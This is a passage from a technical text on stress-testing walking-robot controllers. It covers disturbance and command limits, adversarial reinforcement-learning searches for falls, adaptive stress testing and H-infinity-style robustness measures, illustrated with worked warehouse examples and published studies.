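None of these people was driving a warehouse robot. A research team may steer an expensive robot more gently than a hurried worker would, and an operator may steer a simulated robot more boldly because a fall does no damage. Simulated and real driving therefore need separate estimates. The engineer also has to check whether the commands were logged before or after the smoothing.

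#### Range and rate

The range is the easiest to calculate. It consists of the largest forward, backward, sideways and turning commands in the log. The engineer should also note which of these occur together, because turning while moving at full speed may be harder than doing either alone.

Suppose the fastest reversal in the log takes the command from +0.5 to −0.5 m/s in 0.4 s. The average rate of change is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 m/s². If the thumb starts and stops gently, so that the command follows half a cosine wave, the rate peaks in the middle of the movement at π/2 times the average, or 3.9 m/s².

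The illustrative robot needs a horizontal force of 125 N to follow the average acceleration, and friction provides up to 343 N. In the pendulum model, the ground must push about 0.13 m from the point directly below the centre of mass, and the feet extend 0.3 m in front of and behind that point. A fall during this reversal would therefore suggest a problem with the controller rather than an impossible command.

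Calculating the rate from neighbouring log entries can produce absurd values. If a network delay makes two messages arrive 0.005 s apart instead of 0.05 s, a harmless change of 0.125 m/s appears as an acceleration of 25 m/s². The engineer should use the times the messages were sent, where the log has them, and measure each stick movement from start to finish.

#### How often commands reverse

To count reversals without including small tremors around zero, the engineer can set a threshold on each side of zero, say at 0.1 m/s, and count a reversal whenever the command passes from beyond one threshold to beyond the other. The average frequency is of little use because reversals can cluster. Twelve reversals in an hour average one every five minutes, but six of them may have come within a few seconds while the operator lined the robot up with its charging dock. The shortest time between reversals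 and the longest burst describe such clusters much better.

Suppose 20 hours of warehouse logs contain 240 command reversals. The fastest takes 0.4 s, the shortest time from one reversal to the next is 0.6 s, and the longest burst has six reversals. With the same margin of 1.5 as for shoves, the limits are a maximum rate of change of 3.75 m/s² and a minimum of 0.4 s between reversals. In the invented sweep, the robot fell most often when reversals were 0.4 s apart. However, the sweep changed commands instantly, so the engineer should repeat it with changes of at most 3.75 m/s².

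A margin on how often commands change needs more care than a margin on force, because more frequent changes are not always harder for the robot to handle. The test should cover longer intervals between changes as well as the shortest one allowed.

The command limits for the warehouse, all at the controller's input, might look like this:

| Source | Forward speed | Fastest change | Shortest time between reversals | Basis |
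|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | −0.5 to 1.0 m/s | 3.75 m/s² | 0.4 s, in bursts of up to 9 | 20 hours of logs, with a margin of 1.5 |
| Navigation program | 0 to 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | Never reverses | Settings of the program and its limiter |
| Emergency stop | From up to 1.0 m/s to 0 | Within one control step | One stop per trial | The stop bypasses the limiter |

The emergency stop has its own row because smoothing it lengthens the stopping distance. With deceleration limited to 2.5 m/s², a robot walking at 1 m/s needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. Without the limiter, friction would allow it to stop in about 0.07 m, and the difference could matter to a person who has just stepped out in front of it. But the controller would then have to handle the kind of sudden stop that toppled Rabbit.

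### Faulty programs and intruders

Operator logs can't set a limit for commands from a faulty program or an intruder, because neither is limited by how fast a person's thumb can move. Either could alternate between full speed forward and full speed back with every message. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, describes the wireless link between operator and robot as one place where an attacker could alter commands.

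If a test covers faulty programs, the limit on command changes is whatever the interface accepts. The robot interface documented by Menlo, for example, lists forward and backward speeds of up to 2.0 m/s, sideways speeds of up to 1.0 m/s and turning rates of up to 2.0 rad/s. Two consecutive messages could therefore switch the command from full speed forward to full speed backward, a change of 4 m/s. If they arrived one 0.02 s control step apart and nothing smoothed them, the requested acceleration would be 200 m/s². An operator would not realistically send such commands, but a faulty program could. The fastest switching may not be the most dangerous, so the test should also include a range of switching frequencies.

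Before making a robot walk under such commands, the engineer should check which of them reach the controller. With the motors off, the engineer can send commands outside the permitted range and rate and record what arrives at the controller's input. A fixed limiter directly in front of the controller limits commands from every sender. A limiter earlier in the path does not help if a program can bypass it. If the sender can set or omit the limit, as with the optional limit in Spot's interface, the engineer cannot rely on it when the sender is at fault.

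Results for the full range of commands the interface accepts belong on a separate line of the report from results within the operator's limits. Suppose the robot never falls in 200 trials within the operator's limits but falls in 12 of 50 trials with everything the interface accepts. Combining the trials gives a failure rate of 4.8%, which describes neither situation and depends on how many trials of each kind the tester ran. The first result supports using the robot with ordinary operators, and the second suggests a stricter limiter. Changing the limiter may be quicker than retraining the controller, but if it also applies to stops, a limit of 1 m/s² would increase the stopping distance at 1 m/s to half a metre.

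## Searching for failures inside the limits

Even within strict limits, a robot can meet far more sequences of disturbances than anyone could test. A ten-second walk has 500 control steps, and a push, command or sensor error can take a different value at each one. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to search these sequences for ones that make an ANYmal fall.

They attacked two controllers. The simple one came from the published code of Rudin and colleagues. It has no terrain measurements and relies only on the latest readings. The stronger one, by Miki and colleagues, also uses terrain heights and a memory of earlier readings. Team CERBERUS had used it in the Subterranean Challenge, and it rarely failed in the real world.

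### How the adversary learns

The adversary is a small neural network that receives the same readings as the controller and returns a new disturbance at every control step. The controller stays fixed while the adversary learns which disturbances earn the most reward.

The main part of the reward is a penalty of 1 for every step in which the robot stays up, so an attack scores better the sooner the robot falls. Early in training this penalty gives almost no guidance, because the robot survives nearly every attack and they all score the same. Shi and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the motors beyond their torque limits. With the weights they used to make the robot fall, the reward for one step is:

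−1 + 0.1 × g + 0.05 × (ω₁² + ω₂²) + 5 × (excess torque)

Here g runs from −1 for an upright robot to 1 for one lying on its back, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the body's roll and pitch speeds in radians per second. The excess torque is the fraction by which each motor exceeds its limit, summed over all joints. When the robot stands upright and still, the adversary receives a reward of −1.1 per step. If the body tilts by 20° and rocks at 2 rad/s while one knee motor is 10% over its limit, the reward rises to about −0.39, which favors this attack even though the robot has not fallen.

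Shi and colleagues removed parts of the adversary's reward to see what each contributed. With the full reward, the adversary converged on a successful attack after 240 training iterations. This took 650 iterations without the rewards for tilt and shaking, and 720 without the torque reward. Without the penalty for leaving the robot standing, the adversary never made the robot fall, probably because it could then earn more reward by keeping the robot up and straining its motors.

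Many earlier methods give the adversary the controller's reward with the sign reversed. This failed with a walking controller, which earns most of its reward by following commands accurately. The adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall, because a fall would have set the reward to zero and ended the adversary's gains. A tester who counts falls as failures therefore has to reward the adversary for causing them.

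### Why the disturbances have to be smooth

Against the stronger controller, the adversary could change the commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation and push its feet. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per control step, which gives these physical rates:

| Quantity | Magnitude limit | Largest change in 0.02 s | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
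| Turning-rate command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s² |
| Error in estimated orientation | ±3° | 0.3° | 15°/s |
| Force on a foot | ±15 N | 1.5 N | 75 N/s |

The commands can change as fast as Nav2's smoother allows by default, but the force builds up at a twentieth of the rate of the 150 N hand shove in the earlier example.

An adversary with no restriction on how its output changes tends to jump from one extreme to the other, which engineers call a bang-bang strategy. Its reward does not penalize large disturbances more than small ones, and if a push to the left helps to tip the robot, a push at full force usually helps more. When the robot sways back, the best direction reverses and the output jumps to the opposite limit. The motion-capture data showed that real orientation errors seldom switch direction like this.

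Shi and colleagues made the attacks smoother using Lipschitz regularization. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For the kind of network they used, an upper bound on this constant is easy to calculate by adding up the absolute values of the weights that feed each unit, taking the largest sum in each layer, and multiplying those sums together. If three layers give 4, 5 and 2, the bound is 40, so changing every input by up to 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.4. Halving all the weights lowers the bound to 5 and the largest change to 0.05. During training, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of this bound from the adversary's score, so a steeper response raises the score only if it does enough extra damage to outweigh the penalty.

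This penalty restricts how much the network's output changes with the robot's readings, whereas a rate limit restricts how much it changes over time. When a foot hits the ground, the joint speeds change abruptly within one control step, and even a smooth network may then change its output sharply, which only the rate limit prevents. But a rate limit of 0.3° per step would allow the orientation error to rise and fall by 0.3° in alternate steps, 25 times a second, for the whole test. The penalty discourages such trembling.

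An engineer can compare a rate limit with field records because it has physical units. The strength of the penalty has no physical units, so the only way to judge it is to plot the resulting disturbances and see whether they look like real ones. If a test report gives the penalty but no rate limit, readers can't tell how fast the disturbances could change.

### Attacks on the simple controller

The simple controller had to walk the robot forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body horizontally with up to 100 N along each axis. Shi and colleagues compared these attacks with four ordinary tests in the same force range: a constant random force, a random force that changed every two seconds, the maximum force in a random direction that changed every two seconds, and a single impact of 0.2 s. None of the four tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned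 adversary made it fall every time.

The adversary's pushes were no harder than those in the ordinary tests. A steady sideways push of 100 N is well below the 147 N that would tip the illustrative robot on rigid legs, and 100 N for 0.2 s would change its speed by only 0.4 m/s. The adversary's advantage was that it could choose each push according to the robot's posture at that moment. Rapid changes in force may also have helped, since the adversary could change the force at every control step and the paper gives no rate limit for this experiment.

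Shi and colleagues also compared an adversary with people. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics used joysticks to try to topple the same simulated robot. They could push it with up to 100 N along each axis and override its sideways speed and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three succeeded. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained a slower adversary that could change its output only five times a second. It also received no joint readings, since the volunteers saw only the robot on a screen. The robot survived for an average of 1.38 s against this adversary, and for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 s against the three successful volunteers.

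Five minutes is short compared with the adversary's training, and a specialist with a week to practise might do much better. But the result suggests that pushing a robot around a laboratory for an afternoon is not enough to show that it is hard to knock over.

### Combining small disturbances

The stronger controller withstood every adversary that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only foot forces. Adversaries that combined any two of these, or all three, made it fall. Shi and colleagues note that well-developed controllers often fail in real use from a combination of causes.

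A rough calculation shows how the illustrative robot could tolerate two disturbances separately but not together. In the pendulum model, changing its sideways speed at 2.5 m/s² requires the ground to push 12.7 cm to one side of the centre of mass. The feet reach 15 cm, so this is possible. A 3° error in the robot's estimate of which way is down could shift its body by another 2.6 cm. The total of 15.3 cm is just beyond the feet, so the robot would have to take a corrective step.

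The adversary could also exploit the terrain. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall there, while on flat ground it attacked immediately without turning the robot. This doesn't show how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

Each training run tends to find only one way to make the robot fail. To find others, Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward. When they set the rewards for tilt, shaking and torque to zero, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs. When they raised the weight on torque from 5 to 20, it overloaded a knee motor as a single foot touched down. They warn that such a search is not guaranteed to find every weakness. Their adversary also didn't alter the stronger controller's 208 terrain readings, although errors there could be dangerous too.

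Controllers that calculate a robot's movements from a physical model can also have such weaknesses. Using the same limits on commands and orientation errors, Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot with this kind of controller.

#### The same attack on a real robot

The hardware attack used only commands and orientation errors, not forces. A program can add an error to the orientation estimate before the controller receives it, so no machinery is needed.

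As in simulation, errors of up to 3° toppled the real robot and errors of up to 2° did not. To protect it, Shi and colleagues triggered a stop before it hit the ground. They do not report how many times they ran the hardware test.

This agreement makes it unlikely that a flaw in the simulator caused the failure, at least on flat ground. It does not cover the attacks that included forces on the feet, because nobody has checked those on the real ANYmal.

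### The smallest limit at which the robot falls

A tester can use these attacks to measure robustness by lowering a limit until the robot no longer falls. The lowest limit that still produces a fall is called the smallest failing limit, and a higher value means a more robust controller. For the stronger controller, the smallest failing limit on orientation error is above 2° and no higher than 3°.

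That range depends on the other limits in the test. The robot did not fall even at 3° when the adversary could not change the commands, but it might fall at 2° if the commands could reach 1 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The smallest limit that causes a failure therefore means little unless the report also gives the limits on everything else the adversary could change.

The result of a test at a lower limit can also depend on whether the adversary was trained at that limit. In the 2° test, Shi and colleagues scaled down an attack designed for 3°. The best attack at 2° might use quite different timing, so an adversary trained at 2° could succeed where the scaled-down attack failed. Their force experiments avoided this problem because the adversary received the current maximum force as an extra input and could learn a separate approach for each level.

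In principle, this measure is more consistent than a series of single pushes. Digit sometimes fell after one impact but recovered from a harder one because the timing differed. With a perfect adversary, raising the limit would never turn a failure into a recovery, because the adversary could still use the weaker attacks. In practice, an adversary trained with wide limits may miss an attack that another found with narrow limits.

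A fall at 60 N proves that the true smallest failing limit is 60 N or lower, but survival at 50 N shows only that the adversary used in the test found no way to topple the robot. Suppose a hastily trained adversary makes controller A fall at 80 N, and a thoroughly trained one makes controller B fall at 60 N. A looks more robust, but a thoroughly trained adversary might have made it fall at 50 N.

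To compare controllers fairly, a tester should train a new adversary for each one, with the same limits and the same amount of training. Repeating this from several random starting points and keeping the controller's lowest score reduces the effect of an unlucky run. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) follows part of this procedure. After training a controller alongside an adversary, it freezes the controller and continues to train an adversary to do the most damage. Testing only against the adversary from the controller's own training might give too high a score, because the controller has had a long time to adapt to it. The paper reports no such score for its one method that trains without an adversary, although an adversary can be trained against any frozen controller.

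### Retraining against the adversary

When Shi and colleagues retrained the stronger controller with the adversary in 5% of cases, the adversary used commands, orientation errors and foot forces together.

They then trained new adversaries against the retrained controller. None made the robot fall, even when allowed orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks at up to 5° while an operator applied additional disturbances. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the retrained one. In simulation, average joint torque hardly changed on three of the four terrains tested and fell by 1.76 N·m on rough ground, so the robot had not become safer simply by using more torque.

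The failed attacks at 5° are weaker evidence than the successful ones at 3°, for the reason just given. Another of their experiments shows how a weakness can survive retraining. They trained the simple controller with pushes only from roughly in front and behind, so it never experienced a push straight from the side. An adversary soon toppled it from one side. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a new adversary toppled it from the other side. It resisted pushes from both sides only after another round of retraining.

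*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* used five such rounds on the two-legged TopA. After 1,000 iterations of ordinary training, each round trained the adversary for 200 iterations and then the policy for another 200. In simulated 10-second trials with constant forces of up to 30 N along each axis, the average time before a fall was 8.48 s for the policy trained without an adversary and 9.71 s for the one trained with it. Because trials ended at 10 s, the average doesn't show how much stronger a push the better policy could have withstood. Some of the gain may come from the 1,000 extra iterations of policy training in the five rounds, if the policy trained without an adversary did not receive them.

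In that study, training with an adversary improved ordinary walking in most directions. The error in following commands fell from 0.33 to 0.23 when the robot walked to the right, but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 when it walked backwards.

#### Attacking only at vulnerable moments

An adversary that disturbs the robot at every step can train it to be cautious all the time. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, let their adversary turn the disturbance on or off at each step and penalized it slightly for every step the disturbance was on. The adversary learned to attack mainly when the robot was vulnerable. It did little on flat ground, but when the robot was preparing to climb stairs, it attacked for a few steps and the robot fell.

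The robot was a Unitree G1, and the adversary could falsify its sensor readings and terrain map and alter its motor outputs. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) list the limits in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, an extended version of the same work. The error in the direction of gravity could reach about 2.9°, close to the ANYmal limit. Terrain heights could be off by 20% plus 2.5 cm, and motor torque by 5%. They also used a Lipschitz penalty to smooth the attacks, but the on-off switch means a disturbance can still reach full size in a single step.

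Policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs when the disturbances were random, but in none when an adversary chose disturbances within the same limits. Policies trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% with adversarial ones. The 95.7% may be too high, since Zhang and colleagues do not describe training a new adversary against the finished policies. The limits came from the ranges used for random training, not from field records, so the results are better evidence of which policy is more robust than of what a G1 will encounter in service.

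The gains carried over to real terrain:

| Terrain | Success after random disturbances in training | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate rose by 25 percentage points, from 65.4% to 90.4%. Zhang and colleagues call this a 40% improvement, which is the relative increase, rounded up. They report five groups of ten trials on each terrain, although some reported rates, such as 47%, can't come from exactly 50 trials. No adversary was active in these tests, so the robot had become better at ordinary walking on difficult ground as well as at resisting attacks.

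### When the attacks are too strong

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the limits multiplied by up to four. Larger disturbances in training made the policies walk worse when undisturbed. Performance fell most when the adversary attacked at every step, and those policies did worse than the ones trained with random disturbances. It fell less for policies that had faced only selective attacks. But when Zhang and colleagues set the penalty per attack too high, the adversary attacked so rarely that the policy learned little from it.

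*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. Strong disturbances near the bridge teach the robot to take a safer route if there is one. If the bridge is the only way across, they may make the task impossible, and the robot learns nothing useful from failing every time. The right disturbance strength therefore depends on where the robot is and what it is doing.

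Their method adjusts the disturbance strength at every step. It estimates how well the policy could still do under disturbances of different sizes and aims for the largest one that preserves a chosen share of its performance. Suppose the policy would score 100 without disturbances and 20 under the worst ones. With a share of 0.6, the method aims to keep at least 60% of the 80-point difference, so the policy could still score at least 68.

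Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simple simulated running robot, with errors added to its sensor readings. Policies trained with errors of one fixed size performed well when tested with errors of about that size, but much less well when the errors were considerably smaller or larger. Training with randomly chosen sizes worked over a wider range, and the adaptive method did better still, both with errors and without. The experiment covers one simulated robot and three training runs per setting, but it is a reason not to retrain a warehouse robot only with shoves at its limit of 45 N·s, since most of the shoves it receives will be much weaker.

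The share of training that includes attacks matters, as does the strength of the attacks. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) altered the torque commands of simulated legged robots, as if some motors were too weak and others too strong. They took policies trained on recorded data and trained them further in different ways. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

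| Robot and test | Before further training | Further training without disturbances | With random disturbances | With adversarial disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 111.1 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, under attack | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Ant, undisturbed | 119.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant, under attack | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Adversarial training makes Hopper, a one-legged robot, more robust, but its undisturbed score drops by nearly 27 points. Further training without any disturbances lowers the score by almost 23 points, so the attacks themselves may account for only about four. The four-legged Ant improves at both ordinary walking and withstanding attacks. To measure how the adversary affects undisturbed performance, an engineer needs a comparison policy that received the same amount of further training without it.

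Ayabe and colleagues also tried increasing the share of attacks steadily during training. Between one million and three million training steps, Hopper's undisturbed score fell from 95.1 to 76.5, while HalfCheetah's fell by 3 points and Ant's by just over 1. They then raised the share when the policy was improving and lowered it when the policy was getting worse. With this method, Hopper scored only 75.0 after two million steps but 97.5 after three million, when training ended. An engineer who stopped at two million steps would have concluded that the method ruins ordinary walking, so undisturbed performance is worth measuring at several points during retraining, not only at the end.

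## Sequences that are possible but improbable

A sequence of disturbances can stay within every limit even though the robot will almost certainly never encounter it. Magnitude and rate limits apply to each disturbance separately, so they don't restrict how long the disturbances last, how they combine or how well they are timed. The adversary that toppled the ANYmal read the controller's own inputs and chose a new disturbance every 0.02 s. A passer-by might push as hard, but wouldn't repeatedly push at the worst possible moment for several seconds.

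The slower adversary that competed with volunteers took 1.38 s on average to topple the robot, enough time for about seven choices. If only one direction in four were harmful at each choice (an invented figure), pushes in random directions would match all seven choices about once in 16,000 attempts. But any exact sequence is improbable, even a harmless one. How often the robot falls in service depends on the combined probability of all the sequences that would topple it.

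### How often near-limit events coincide

In an invented example, the warehouse robot falls only if three near-limit events happen within the same second:

| Event | Average frequency | Chance in a given second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast command reversal | 12 times an hour | 1 in 300 |
| Orientation error close to 3°, lasting 1 s | 3.6 times an hour | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hard stumble | Once in 10 hours | 1 in 36,000 |

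If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply to about 1 in 10.8 billion, or once in 3 million hours of walking. A fleet that walks 2,000 hours a week would encounter that combination about once every 29 years.

Suppose the warehouse has a wet ramp, where the robot spends 1% of its time and where half of the events of each kind happen. On the ramp, each event is 50 times as frequent as its average, so the chances rise to 1 in 6, 1 in 20 and 1 in 720. All three coincide once in 24 hours on the ramp, or once in 2,400 hours of walking overall. The same fleet would encounter the combination about every eight days, although the average frequency of each event has not changed.

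Even this calculation treats the events as independent once the robot is on the ramp. But a stumble can cause an orientation error, and an alarmed operator may then pull the joystick back. The engineer can't detect such links from separate counts of stumbles, errors and reversals, and so needs a record of all three with synchronized timestamps.

### A budget for the whole trial

One remedy is to limit the total disturbance in a trial as well as each individual disturbance. Suppose the busiest minute in the warehouse record contained two shoves with a combined impulse of 50 N·s. With the usual margin of 1.5, the adversary may use up to three shoves and 75 N·s per minute. Without a limit on the total, it could push with 150 N for ten seconds and deliver 1,500 N·s, 20 times as much.

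The total should add up the sizes of the pushes regardless of direction, because otherwise a push to the left would cancel one to the right. Some methods add up squared forces instead, so gentle pushes add very little to the total. One push of 100 N then adds as much as a hundred pushes of 10 N, although the hundred pushes deliver ten times the impulse if all the pushes last equally long.

A limit on the total size of disturbances does not stop an attack from timing them perfectly. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared two attacks that could alter a policy's actions by the same total amount. One had a fixed limit for each step. The other had a single limit for a window of several steps and simulated the policy's next moves to decide when to make its changes. The second attack did significantly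 more damage.

*ACReL* (2021) describes an adversary that tries to push a simulated agent into lava before the agent reaches its goal. In one run, the adversary saved part of its budget until the agent had to pass close to the lava, then used the rest. An adversary allowed to shove a robot three times might similarly save all three shoves for the top of a staircase.

### What the adversary can know

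The look-ahead attack needs the policy's neural network and a copy of its simulator, which no passer-by has. A tester can therefore also restrict what the adversary observes and how often it acts. Possible settings for the warehouse are:

| What the adversary observes | How often it chooses | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| All the controller's inputs | Every 0.02 s | The worst case |
| The robot's visible posture, 0.25 s late | Five times a second | Someone trying hard to topple the robot |
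| The robot's position in the aisle | Once per encounter | A careless passer-by |
| Nothing | Once, before the trial | An event unrelated to the robot's movements |

Removing some of the adversary's information may not be enough to imitate carelessness. Even without joint readings, the slower adversary trained by Shi and colleagues caused more violent falls than the volunteers did. The robot rolled over at an average of 5.04 rad/s, compared with 1.53 to 2.80 rad/s for the three successful volunteers. The tester also has to reduce the number of decisions the adversary makes.

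These restrictions should differ between disturbances. A foot can catch on a pallet only while it is swinging, so an adversary that causes stumbles needs data on which foot is in the air, but it does not need that data to time a shove.

### Rewarding likely failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that failures "can almost always be reached" in many settings. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment. Their method therefore searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, to look for the most likely ways for aircraft to come dangerously close.

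The adversary's reward at each step depends on the situation:

- log p(x | s) while the trial continues, where p is the probability density of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s
- a fixed bonus if the trial ends in a failure
- −d if the trial ends without a failure, where d measures how far the system was from failing

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one earns the highest total. The bonus must exceed −d by enough to make causing a failure worthwhile. If log-probability lowers the total by 30 for the likeliest fall and by 10 for a trial without a fall, the adversary scores better by leaving the robot alone unless the gap between the bonus and −d is at least 20.

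*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a version in which a failure scores 0 and a trial without one scores −α or lower. In its example, the adversary pushes a cart that is balancing a pole. There, α is 10,000, and a trial without a failure loses up to 1,000 more points depending on how far the cart and pole were from failing. For a walking robot, that distance could be the gap between the capture point and the edge of the feet.

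#### What a push costs

Suppose the force on the illustrative robot in each half-second follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 N. Compared with no push, a push of F newtons reduces the log-likelihood of the sequence by F²/(2 × 20²). One push of 100 N reduces it by 12.5, while five pushes of 20 N reduce it by 2.5 in total. The five gentle pushes are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the single hard one, so the search will rank them higher if they also topple the robot.

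The result changes if hard pushes are more common than a normal distribution implies. In a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the log-likelihood penalty is proportional to the size of the force. With the same standard deviation, both sequences have a penalty of 7.1, so they are equally likely.

The search should also treat each shove as a single disturbance, with the adversary choosing its size, direction and starting time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, if the adversary instead picked a new force every 0.02 s from this normal distribution, a steady 100 N shove lasting 0.4 s would count as 20 separate unlikely events and receive a total penalty of 250.

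The calculation can account for common causes through the state s. For example, p may be higher on the wet ramp than elsewhere. Another option is the Mahalanobis distance, which Koren and colleagues use to score how unlikely a pedestrian's movements and a car's sensor errors are. It measures how far a set of values is from the average, accounting for correlation. If an orientation error and a foot force are each two standard deviations above average, the squared distance is 8 when they are uncorrelated but only 4.4 when their correlation is 0.8.

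#### Where the search goes wrong

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. A search can also find a failure but miss more likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than a tree search did.

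The most likely failure may be one that no controller could have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing often made a pedestrian walk into a car that was behaving properly. They changed the reward to count only collisions in which the car had broken a set of driving rules. The search then found more useful cases, such as a car that failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor errors. They also tried rewarding failures that differed from those already found, since the original method kept finding the same kind.

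Walking robots have no such rules, but a tester could ignore any fall if a reference controller also falls under the same disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe a related method that runs two systems side by side and searches for the most likely sequence that makes only one of them fail. For controllers A and B, this would find the most likely disturbances that topple B but not A, which would help a buyer choose between the two controllers.

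### Dividing damage by disturbance

H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering, uses no probabilities. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes its aim as minimizing the worst-case ratio of the controller's total cost to the sum of the squared disturbances. Finding the best controller directly is usually too hard, so engineers choose a level γ and look for a controller whose cost stays below γ² times that sum for every disturbance. They then adjust γ until they find roughly the lowest level that is possible.

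An adversary rewarded by this ratio gains nothing by pushing harder than necessary. Suppose a 20 N·s shove makes the illustrative robot stagger, for a penalty of 2 points, and shoves of 40 and 60 N·s both topple it, for a penalty of 100 each. Dividing each penalty by the squared impulse gives 0.005, 0.063 and 0.028, so the 40 N·s shove scores best.

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, applied the idea to four-legged robots by training the controller against a second program that disturbs it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, use the ratio itself as the training objective, in logarithmic form:

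log(total cost) − log(sum of squared disturbances)

If the adversary increases every force by 10%, the sum of squares rises by 21%, so the change helps the adversary only if the cost rises by more than 21%. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, instead penalized the adversary for squared disturbances, which required repeatedly adjusting the penalty's weight during training.

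Lee and Lee tested the new method on simulated pendulums balanced on a cart, with a constant sideways force in place of the adversary. With a double pendulum and a force of 4 units, their controller let the pendulum fall in 8% of trials, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. At 6 units, above the adversary's limit of 5 during training, the pendulum fell in 78% of trials with their controller and 87% to 100% with the others. With a single pendulum, which is easier to balance, their controller ranked only third of six under the largest force. Its cost without any disturbance was also about three times that of the best method.

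These results concern training and do not show how the controllers would perform under the worst disturbance. Lee and Lee also say that their ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because they calculate it for one adversary rather than every possible disturbance. They kept fixed limits on the force as well.

A tester who uses such a ratio still has to decide how many newtons of force count as equal to one degree of orientation error. Dividing each disturbance by its standard deviation is a natural choice, but the sum of squares is then, up to a constant, twice the negative log probability density under independent normal distributions. The ratio therefore treats hard pushes as very improbable and ignores the possibility that a single cause, such as the wet ramp, produces several disturbances.

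### Comparing separate and combined tests

The combined effect of disturbances is a separate question from how often they coincide. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) examined whether the results of separate tests can predict the result of a combined one. They tested six policies for simulated robot arms under changes to the camera, lighting, the arm's starting position, image quality, the execution of movements and the wording of instructions. In each of 400 cases per severity level, they applied the six changes separately and then all at once, from the same starting state.

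The tests applied each numerical change at 2, 4 and 8 times a fixed reference amount so that severities could be compared. Some reference amounts came from measurements. For example, the changes to how the arm executed movements made it miss its intended path by roughly 10, 20 and 40 mm. The camera, lighting and image-quality scales came from ranges chosen in advance, and changes to the wording of commands had no numerical scale. None of these scales measures how often the changes occur or coincide in real use.

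If success in each of the six separate tests were independent of success in the others, the share of cases that pass all six would be the product of the six success rates. Six rates of 90%, for example, would give 53%. For the OpenVLA-OFT policy, the actual share at the lowest severity was 4.6 percentage points higher than the product, because the same cases tended to fail in several tests.

Even the true share did not predict the results when the changes were combined. At the middle severity, 13.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's cases passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while 13.75% failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The share of cases that passed every separate test therefore differed from the share that passed the combined test by only 0.25 points, although more than a quarter of the cases had different outcomes. For another policy, VLA-JEPA, 13% of cases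 failed the combined test at the lowest severity, and three quarters of those had passed every separate test.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because three of the policies choose their actions partly at random. Repeating the tests with those three gave similar rates, but chance alone could also produce that result. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so its results are stronger evidence that the combination itself matters.

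A tester can use the same design for a walking robot by starting each trial in the same posture and applying the same shove, command reversal and orientation error, first separately and then together. The only combination Sawada and Kasahara tested was all six changes at once, so they could not tell which changes interacted. Three disturbances have only four combinations (three pairs and all three together), so the tester can run them all.

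### Choosing between worst-case and likelihood-based searches

A worst-case search needs limits on disturbances and commands but not their probabilities, so it can reveal a defect even when nobody knows how often the conditions for it arise. It also suits tests against intruders, who choose when to act. But if the search finds twenty ways to topple the robot, the engineer can't tell from it which to fix first.

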